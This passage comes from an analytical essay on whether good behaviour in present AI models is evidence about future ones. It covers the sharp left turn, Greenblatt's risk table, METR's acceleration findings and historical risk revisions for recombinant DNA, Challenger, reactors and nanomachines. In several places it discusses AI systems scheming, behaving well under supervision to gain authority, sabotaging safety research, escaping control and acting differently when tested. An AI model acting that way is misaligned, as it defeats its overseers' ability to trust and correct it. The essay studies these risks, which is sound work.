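Soares thinks a system could break the pattern by redesigning itself, but that this isn't the only way, although many people assume it is. He points out that humans overtook the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* suggests another route, in which AI assistants run for long periods and do most of their learning while in use. Their behaviour may then depend less on what developers trained and more on whatever drives the assistants happen to have. This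 change could come quickly, because learning in use is much faster than training.

Soares's 2022 argument predicts that present models will seem well aligned and will do better and better on tests of alignment, giving people a false sense of security. Models' behaviour has improved a great deal since then. But people who think alignment is fairly easy expected the same improvement, so it is only weak evidence for either view over the other.

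The premise that goals won't carry over rests heavily on the evolution example, which Quintin Pope criticized in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that the cause of the sudden rise in human abilities won't recur. People learn far more quickly than genes change, but for most of prehistory nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once language and culture let people pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated rapidly. AI developers already train their systems on this accumulated knowledge, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of sudden gains.

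Pope also disputes the inference drawn from condom use, arguing that modern people learned their desires in the cities where they grew up, rather than learning them on the ancient savannah and then behaving differently in a new setting. Evolution could only adjust the genes that build a brain and its basic rewards, whereas developers can directly train the behaviour they want.

Soares's defenders can answer that culture requires people to judge which new ideas are sound and build on them, as well as pass on knowledge. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without receiving any new information. An AI system that could do this in every field would keep creating situations that nobody had trained it for. This version of the argument no longer depends on genes, but it also no longer has a historical example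 of goals failing to carry over.

Beren Millidge also argues, in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, that goals are likely to carry over better than abilities because it is usually easier to know what people want than to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a deadly virus can still oppose making one, and a system might similarly learn preferences about things far beyond its abilities. This helps only if the system acts on what it knows about people's wishes.

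### More authority and fewer checks

An AI system could also become more dangerous without changing, because people use it differently. This argument assumes that developers and customers will give more capable systems more authority and less supervision, and that systems that behave well under supervision may not do so without it. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear's two elder daughters flatter him until he hands over his kingdom, and he learns how they treat him without power only after he has given it up.

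The same model can do much more harm when it is used more and checked less. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one action in a thousand. If it takes 1,000 actions a day and people catch 99% of its mistakes, one serious mistake gets through every 100 days. If it takes a million actions a day and people catch only half its mistakes, 500 get through every day. This is true whether the mistakes are erratic or purposeful. A takeover would require more than many accidents, but having fewer people watching would also make it easier for a system with an unintended goal to act.

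If this argument is right, even untrustworthy models should do little serious damage at present, because people still check the work that matters most. The record so far is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with trustworthy models.

People may not be so careless, however. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the much slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable on less important work long before anyone gives it control over something important. If so, deployment would expand in small steps, each providing evidence about the next.

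Their reply is convincing for faults that show up in ordinary work, such as misunderstanding an instruction. It is weaker against a system that behaves well on less important work to gain authority. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve before and during deployment. AI companies are also an exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as it is ready. The agents in METR's investigation were running inside those companies.

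### Rising risk without a jump

The third premise of the reassuring argument can fail even if every change is gradual. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why misalignment risk rises with capability. He expects more capable systems to be more likely to work deliberately against their developers, partly because they will do more reasoning that people can't read. People will also use these systems more and give them more freedom to act. Finally, the systems will be better at doing harm, whether by quietly sabotaging safety research, escaping their developers' control, or defeating humanity after an escape.

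Greenblatt estimates the risk for three levels of capability, assuming that the developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment.

| What the AI systems can do | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Make AI research and development three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make it ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automate it, with humans adding little | 25% |

The percentages measure how bad a risk is compared with an AI takeover. A 5% risk is one that a person would trade for a 5% chance of a takeover, so it can include lesser disasters. Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and thinks they depend heavily on the details of the systems.

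The risk becomes 20 times as large between the first two levels. If the three reasons multiplied together and contributed equally, each would have to grow only about 2.7-fold (2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 20), so someone watching any one of them would see a fairly modest increase. In this example, a good record at the first level would also be weak reassurance about the third, where the risk is 100 times as large.

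Greenblatt expects some warning, though. In most of the futures the essay considers, it becomes plausible that systems will work against their developers well before they are powerful enough to create most of the risk. Researchers would then have time to study the problem in systems that aren't yet very dangerous. Greenblatt is less confident that this order would hold if models keep reasoning in readable text, but considers such futures substantially safer overall.

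### Only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that warnings of this kind won't be enough. Developers can experiment as much as they like on systems too weak to kill everyone, but they will eventually have to apply what they have learned to a system that is strong enough to do so. If their methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them.

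Steam power provides a milder example. Inventors had been building steam pumps for decades when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot completed a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. A pump stays where it is, so experience with pumps would not have revealed the need for brakes. Cugnot reportedly ran his vehicle into a wall. Later engineers could learn from the crash, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a similar chance with superintelligent AI.

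This argument concerns how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. If a safety method has a 90% chance of working on a new kind of system, developers who can keep trying will almost certainly succeed, while developers with a single attempt will fail one time in ten. To conclude that developers with a single attempt will *probably* fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to think that methods developed on weak systems will break down on strong ones, such as a discontinuity in ability, incentives or goals. The argument also assumes a fairly clear line between systems that people can correct and systems they can't. If systems cross that line gradually, or if many systems of similar strength keep one another in check, developers may get more than one attempt.

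In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write flawed code and found that it also began praising Nazis and behaving badly in other ways. This gives some reason for hope, because if one kind of bad behaviour brings others with it, training a model to behave well in one respect may improve it in many. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one", because it suggests that fairly weak AI systems will be more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected.

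They think it matters little for superintelligence, because they doubt that what the model has learned as "goodness" is the real thing. It might, for example, put too much weight on agreeing with other people. They also cite Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They expect a bad result if a superintelligence pushed the world as far as possible towards such a flawed idea of goodness.

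They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. For example, ChatGPT will agree that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions itself. They say the important thing is whatever makes a model play a good character in one conversation and a bad one in another, and that nobody knows how to make a single concept govern all of this.

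The worry about a flawed idea of goodness assumes that a system will pursue one idea to the extreme. A system with mixed and limited motives might do much less harm with a roughly correct idea. The gap between knowing and acting is a better objection because present models already show it. But researchers can measure this gap, and if it kept shrinking as models improved, that would be further evidence against the book's conclusion.

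Yudkowsky and Soares are at least consistent in calling the result slightly favourable, as long as they would have called the opposite result slightly unfavourable. Their confidence also limits how much any one experiment can change their view. A person who is 95% sure of disaster, and sees evidence that is twice as likely if they are wrong as if they are right, should still be about 90% sure.

### Theories that fit any present

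Several of these arguments imply that AI will look fine until it is too late. Critics say this makes them impossible to test. A theory compatible with anything we might observe today can't gain support from what we do observe, and it should become less credible relative to a rival whose specific predictions turn out to be right.

Some critics go further and say that the old theories did make predictions about present systems, and that those predictions were wrong. If human wishes were as hard to convey to a machine as many writers about AI risk once suggested, making GPT-4 helpful should have been very difficult. But training on human ratings was enough to make it do roughly what people meant. These critics think it matters a great deal when such simple training stops working, because if it works until systems are somewhat more intelligent than people, those systems could help align the next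 ones. Each generation it works for should therefore be reassuring.

Defenders answer that their theory was always about systems much more capable than today's, so a good theory of current systems doesn't refute it. If both theories make the same predictions about current systems, then evidence from those systems doesn't favor either one. Some defenders also expect training on human ratings to fail once systems understand their own situation well, pursue goals persistently, and reason in ways that people can't follow. GPT-4 met these conditions only partly.

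Soares named in advance some observations that he wouldn't count as evidence against his view, such as a model's skill at answering moral questions, so that nobody could later accuse him of making excuses. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels and hoped to recognise them when they came. He admitted that his theory has the "inconvenient property" that sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late.

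This answer is reasonable, but if present models can't be evidence against a theory, their failures can't be evidence for it either, so its defenders have to rely on the arguments alone. The theory also loses some support as AI systems improve without a discontinuity, unless its defenders place the whole change beyond anything people will observe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a discontinuity and that, if one comes, it is equally likely to come at any of ten levels of capability. Their estimate should fall to 33% after AI systems pass five levels without one, and to 17% after eight. Someone who expects the change only at the tenth level would still be at 50% after nine.

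### Combining thought experiments with trends

Steinhardt tries to use both kinds of reasoning in his series. He calls the things people compare future AI systems to "anchors". These include present models, humans and ideal optimisers. An ideal optimiser is an imaginary system that does whatever best achieves its goal, and ideas such as the treacherous turn come from thought experiments about it. Present models are the obvious place to start, but someone who considered only the models of their time would have missed many abilities that emerged later.

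*Anchor weights for ML* gives present models a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, and thought experiments 2. Several others, including humans and evolution, get 0.5 or less because each is only a single example. It says that giving thought experiments twice the weight of present models would also be defensible, but that a ratio of five to one in either direction would not. It suggests that many people use such a ratio without realising it.

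Suppose that experience with present models suggests a 5% chance that advanced systems will scheme, and that thought experiments suggest 40%. If we give the first estimate twice the weight of the second, the average is about 17%. Giving the first five times the weight lowers the average to 11%, and giving the second five times the weight raises it to 34%. People who accept both estimates could therefore reach answers that differ threefold, depending on the weights they choose.

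One commenter fairly objected that it is hard to assign weights without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Evidence from present models should count for a lot when forecasting how next year's models will fail at programming. It should count for less when forecasting what a system would do if it could escape correction, because few present models have been in a similar position.

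Steinhardt also criticises thought experiments. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, while he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Thought experiments also rely on tidy notions, such as "goals", that may not fit real networks. His biggest disagreement with people who reason mainly this way is that he thinks well-chosen experiments on present systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Thought experiments are useful for deciding what to test. The treacherous turn, for example, made him more interested in inspecting models' internals and looking for cases where larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations, though the evidence he had seen by 2022 showed larger models coping better.

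### Faster progress in 2026

By late 2026, there was evidence that AI progress had departed from its earlier trend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

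The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping its competitors.

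METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt used a slightly different quantity, but this estimate suggests that Anthropic was still below the lowest level in Greenblatt's table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

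A second METR report, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examines loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. It fits two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, using figures that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

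This apparent discontinuity may have an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pre-training and then solved its problems. Two years of delayed research would then have taken effect within a few months, along with computing power that the company hadn't been able to use. On this account, the steep line reflects catching up and will flatten out. Pope explains human progress similarly, as the release of a reserve that people could use only once.

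METR's findings are most directly relevant to AI systems' abilities. They show that the pace of AI progress can change within a year, which weakens any forecast that simply extends an old trend. But they don't show that a particular dangerous ability appeared without warning, and people can still measure progress when it speeds up.

If AI accounts for most of the acceleration, Anthropic must already be relying on it for a substantial part of its research. That would be earlier and faster adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity would lead us to expect, though inside an AI company and not in the wider economy. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from each generation's failures. If capability rises twice as fast, developers have half as long to study systems at any given level before stronger ones replace them. This makes the one-chance argument more pressing,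 but its premises are no more likely to be true.

The findings provide almost no evidence about incentives or how goals form. METR measured how quickly models were improving at their tasks, and faster improvement is equally compatible with good and bad motives. Loss is even less informative because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers train a model to get results and behave well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. If two models with the same loss can differ that much in what they can do, they could also differ in what they try to do, and the loss curve wouldn't show it.

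## Four technologies whose risks were re-estimated

Nobody can yet check whether more capable AI systems will follow the pattern of present ones. People faced similar uncertainty about other new technologies when they estimated the dangers with little experience, then revised their estimates as evidence came in. We now know a good deal about how accurate those estimates were for recombinant DNA, the space shuttle and nuclear reactors. Self-replicating nanomachines differ from these because the estimate changed even though nobody has ever built one.

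### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Molecular biologists did much of their work in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that genes from a tumour virus would end up in a microbe that could live inside people.

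Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains that a bacterium carries small loops of DNA in addition to its main DNA. To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut a loop open with an enzyme and let a piece of DNA from another species join it. They then put the loop back into a bacterium, and when the bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The foreign piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, but in the early 1970s nobody knew whether such a piece could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one.

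In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume them. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. They wanted to defer a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

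They also expected to be wrong about some of the risks. In their summary statement, they called the ratings interim and said that future experience would raise or lower them. Before they had any evidence, they listed the questions they most needed to answer to revise their estimate, including how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms.

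The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the conference's principles into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment. The lowest resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The rules also called for biological containment, which meant using microbes that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The standard choice was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. Researchers weakened some versions further by making them depend on chemicals that are scarce in nature.

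At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that E. coli K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot make it cause disease. They reasoned that to start an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the body, resist its defences, do damage and spread to other people. K-12 can't even establish itself in the human gut, and an experiment typically adds no more than one gene.

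Researchers also tested the feared mechanism directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria to see whether mice caught the virus from them. A lawsuit on behalf of an infant who lived near the laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, delayed the experiment, but in early 1978 the judge in *Mack v. Califano* refused to block it (Smith, 1978). The judge noted that the researchers would use the highest level of containment and a strain designed to die outside the laboratory, and that nobody had linked polyoma to human disease.

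To interpret such a test, the researchers had to know how infectious the virus's DNA is on its own. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Even so, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate at least a thousand times that amount did not become infected. In related experiments the team published the same year, mice did not catch the virus from eating live bacteria that carried its DNA. Injecting some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice.

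These results are much stronger evidence than a general record of good behaviour, because the test could easily have come out positive. Suppose the experiment had a 90% chance of showing that bacteria could pass on a tumour virus if they could do so readily. A negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and would lower an estimate of 30% to about 4%. By comparison, the hypothetical researcher who thought present AI failures only slightly informative lowered their estimate from 30% to 28%.

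Some scientists disagreed about what the evidence showed. A Harvard microbiologist who took part in meetings of the NIH's advisory committee complained in December 1979 that the polyoma results pointed towards danger, presumably because of the infections from injected DNA. Weakened bacteria had also survived in people at higher levels than predicted. A recent NIH conference had suggested testing ordinary strains of *E. coli*, since if even those didn't spread foreign genes, laboratory strains were unlikely to, but nobody had yet run the tests.

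Berg, by contrast, no longer saw much reason for concern. In a letter to the NIH's director that month, Berg (1979) explained that the scientists behind the 1974 warning had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, some able to live in people, and loops of DNA that could move between bacteria. Berg doubted that they would have issued the warning in the same way if they had known that almost everyone would use K-12 and loops that do not move between bacteria.

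The estimate therefore fell because scientists learned more about the danger and because they switched to a safer system, partly in response to the warning. The experiments with K-12 were good evidence about K-12, the system most laboratories used, but much weaker evidence about the mixture of strains that Berg's committee had feared in 1974.

The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, a few months before the polyoma results appeared, so it relied more on the Falmouth consensus and experience than on those results. It then revised the rules roughly every three months. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a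 new epidemic disease.

We can calculate how much risk a clean record like this rules out. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n* per trial. A million harmless clones would put the risk below about three in a million per clone. But this bound applies only to the kinds of clone that people made. The original rules banned the experiments that looked most dangerous, so the early record contains little evidence about them.

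Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, warns against using the later absence of harm to judge the Asilomar decision. A precaution can be reasonable when people take it and still turn out to have been unnecessary.

### The space shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced the cause to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against the burning gas inside. On this launch a seal failed, and a jet of flame escaped.

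Engineers had known for years that the seals were faulty. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or leaked past them, which the design didn't allow for. But every shuttle came back, and NASA managers grew used to the damage.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Erosion on one flight, he wrote, had reached a third of the ring's radius, whereas in a test a ring had failed only when someone cut it a whole radius deep. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack means they have misunderstood something, and the two thirds that remain aren't a margin of safety.

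A harmless failure can thus be evidence of danger if people don't understand why the damage stopped where it did. They can't know that it will stop there next time, particularly when conditions change.

Challenger launched at 31°F, just below freezing, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold and is slower to fill a gap. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that built the boosters discussed the forecast with NASA managers in a three-hour teleconference, according to course material from the University of Waterloo. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their own managers overruled them.

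Part of the problem was that people had compared the temperatures of only the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights with no damage, it became clear that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
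| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Most of the information was in the undamaged flights, which people had set aside because nothing had gone wrong on them. A researcher who collects only the failures of AI models runs the same risk, because it is hard to tell what makes models fail without a record of the conditions under which they behave well.

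In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of what the evidence could have shown before the launch. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. Both figures depend on models they fitted after the accident, and the estimate for 31°F extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But even a rough estimate of 13% would have been a strong reason to wait for warmer weather.

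If the risk of failure was 13%, Challenger still had a good chance of returning safely. A safe return would have given NASA a success at a record low temperature, which it might have taken as proof that cold didn't matter.

Feynman also found that people at NASA disagreed about the overall risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

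The 24 safe flights before Challenger could hardly settle this disagreement. A run of 24 successes had a probability of about 79% if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if management was. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should have moved only slightly, to 44% for the engineers and 56% for management. But a single loss is a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure, so after Challenger the same person should have been about 99.9% sure that the engineers were nearer the truth.

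NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and people had again started treating it as a maintenance problem. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### Nuclear reactors

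Severe reactor accidents are too rare for regulators to estimate their frequency by counting them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. The study instead traced the chains of events that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the probabilities. The result was about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

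A calculation of this kind can be wrong if it leaves out a chain of events or misjudges how the failures in a chain affect one another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The instruments made the reactor appear to have plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they worked out what had happened and shut a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was unharmed.

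Eighteen months later, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also misread the situation and cut back the emergency water. This time the reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half of the core melted. Engineers at the manufacturer had recognised the danger after Davis-Besse, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators.

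According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study had already recommended in 1978 that the NRC use the study's methods to analyse such minor events. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed the reports that nuclear plant owners must file when equipment fails or something unexpected happens. According to the NRC, they looked for events that required a plant's safety systems to respond, and for failures of those systems. Such an event is called a precursor because it completes part of a chain that could end in severe core damage. They considered 52 events in the 1969–1979 records significant, according to the report's abstract, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

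The method estimates how likely severe damage was, given that the event had happened. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a relief valve has stuck open, as one did at Davis-Besse, and the core is in danger only if two more things go wrong.

1. The operators fail to close the backup valve in time, with a probability of 0.1.
2. The emergency cooling also fails, or the operators turn it off, with a probability of 0.05.

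If these failures are independent, the probability of severe damage is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. But the same misleading gauge could cause both. Operators who think the reactor has too much water have little reason to look for a leak or leave the emergency cooling on. Suppose operators who miss the open valve have a 50% chance of also turning off the cooling. The probability of severe damage is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times higher.

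The analyst repeats this for every precursor, adds up the results and divides the total by the amount of operating experience. Suppose reactors have run for 400 reactor-years without a severe accident, and the records contain three kinds of event.

| Event | Number of times | Probability of severe damage each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve sticks open | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Backup power fails during a shutdown | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
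| One cooling pump is out of service | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| All events | 122 | | 0.16 |

Dividing 0.16 by 400 gives 0.0004, or one severe accident per 2,500 reactor-years. An analyst who looked only at accidents would have seen none in 400 reactor-years and, by the rule used for the harmless clones, could have concluded only that the rate was probably below one in about 130 reactor-years. The two stuck valves account for most of the estimated risk, although they make up less than 2% of the events. Wrongly treating the operators' two mistakes as independent would have reduced the total to 0.07 and cut the estimated risk by more than half.

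From the real records, the NRC estimates 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the central figure in the Reactor Safety Study. Three events contributed heavily to this estimate: the accident at Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a control-cable fire at another plant.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because severe core damage is a broader category than a core melt. The estimate also includes Three Mile Island, which by itself adds about 2.5 per 1,000 because reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years in that period. The report's high figure was controversial, and an average over eleven years doesn't account for improvements that owners made during that time. The analysts planned to include more information about individual plants in later studies, according to the NRC's record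 of a meeting.

Despite these weaknesses, the method allowed the NRC to learn from events that hurt nobody. The 1984 report in the same series, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, describes 48 precursors and again uses the probability that each would lead to severe damage. NASA had measured how much of each eroded O-ring was left. A precursor analyst would also have identified what else had to go wrong for an accident to happen and estimated how likely that was on a cold morning.

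### Self-replicating nanomachines

The nanomachines that alarmed people in the 1980s existed only on paper, so scientists could not study them as they had studied bacteria, boosters and reactors. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom. Some could also copy themselves. If one made a copy every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler warned that machines able to live on ordinary plants and soil could escape, spread like pollen and consume the living world. People called this scenario "grey goo".

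"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argued that nobody needs such machines. A manufacturer could build a factory the size of a desktop appliance, with its molecular tools fixed in place. The factory would need purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. It might make parts for another factory, but it couldn't move around or feed on leaves. Drexler's press article "You have been 'grey gooed'" (2004) says that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient for manufacturing.

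Building a machine that could replicate in the wild would be much harder. It would have to carry its own instructions, find and process raw materials, and survive sun and rain, within a microscopic body. Customers would gain nothing from these abilities. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban such machines anyway. They considered weapons a bigger problem, because weapons built with advanced manufacturing would be easier to make than grey goo, and governments would have reasons to pay for them.

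This moved the concern from accidents to deliberate misuse. How much it should lower an estimate of the total risk depends on how likely accidents and misuse each seemed before. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophic accident at 5% and of catastrophic misuse at 5%. If the argument convinces them that accidents are ten times less likely, their estimate of the accident risk falls to 0.5%, but their estimate of the total falls only from about 10% to 5.5%.

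Phoenix and Drexler based the change on a comparison of two designs and a prediction about which one people would build, not on an observation. Their argument is fairly persuasive about manufacturers, who would save money by leaving out the dangerous features, but less so about someone who wants those features. In *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, still calls grey goo possible, though unlikely.

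Commercial pressure made grey goo less likely because a desktop factory is more useful without the ability to roam and feed itself. For AI, that pressure works in the opposite direction. An agent that can overcome unexpected obstacles for days is more useful than one that can't, so companies have little reason to leave that ability out. Barnett and Gillen argue that a takeover would need the same ability.

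### Comparing the cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Space shuttle | Nuclear reactors | Nanomachines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared or assumed | Altered gut bacteria would spread disease | Managers assumed about 1 loss in 100,000 flights | A study estimated 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Escaped machines would consume the living world |
| Observed | K-12 can't settle in the gut; mice that ate altered bacteria stayed uninfected | O-rings were damaged on 7 of 24 flights, and every shuttle returned | Equipment failures and mistakes that stopped short of disaster | Nothing, since nobody had built one |
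| Inferred | Most experiments were safe | There was a margin of safety | After 1979, severe damage was more likely than the study had implied | Accidents were unlikely and weapons a bigger worry |
| Resemblance to the system at issue | Close for K-12, weaker for other strains | Same design, but much colder weather | Close, though plants differed | None to observe; the argument compared designs |
| What followed | The NIH relaxed its rules, and no epidemic came | NASA lost Challenger, then Columbia | The NRC made precursor analysis routine | The question remains open |

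The downward revisions relied on an understanding of the mechanism. Biologists could explain why K-12 wouldn't become an epidemic microbe, and Phoenix and Drexler could name the parts a desktop factory would lack. NASA's managers had seen a run of good outcomes but couldn't adequately explain why the damage had stayed small.

By this comparison, Fabien Roger's argument about DeepSeek R1 is better evidence than a count of models that haven't schemed, because Roger tries to explain why the model doesn't scheme. His explanation may be wrong, as the commenters pointed out, but researchers can test it. Someone who noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage did no real damage, and that the model confessed when asked, would be reasoning like NASA's managers unless they could explain why the next model would confess.

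The four cases can't show how often fears about new technologies turn out to be exaggerated. People remember them because of how they ended, and anyone choosing examples today already knows most of the outcomes. A writer could make warnings about AI look foolish by choosing only recombinant DNA and grey goo, or make reassurance look foolish by choosing only Challenger and Three Mile Island. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the technologies that worried experts at the time, before knowing what became of them, and then follow them all.

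It also matters who revised the estimates. Berg and Drexler had raised the alarms themselves, so they had to admit in public that they had overstated a danger, which makes their change of mind somewhat more credible. But both wanted their fields to advance, and restrictions or public fear stood in the way. AI researchers who report that present models are better behaved than they expected are often in a similar position, especially if they work for the companies that make those models.

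The systems also changed more slowly than AI models do. Laboratories used K-12 for decades, and NASA flew the same basic booster on every mission before Challenger, so a finding about either stayed relevant for years. An AI company may replace a model within months, which also weakens the comparison with apes who learned signs.

The most important difference is that none of these systems could change its behaviour in response to being tested. A rubber ring doesn't seal better during an inspection, and a bacterium can't recognise an experiment and delay its effects until afterwards. Mice that stayed healthy in the polyoma tests were therefore good evidence about mice outside the laboratory. Good behaviour by an AI model that can recognise a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

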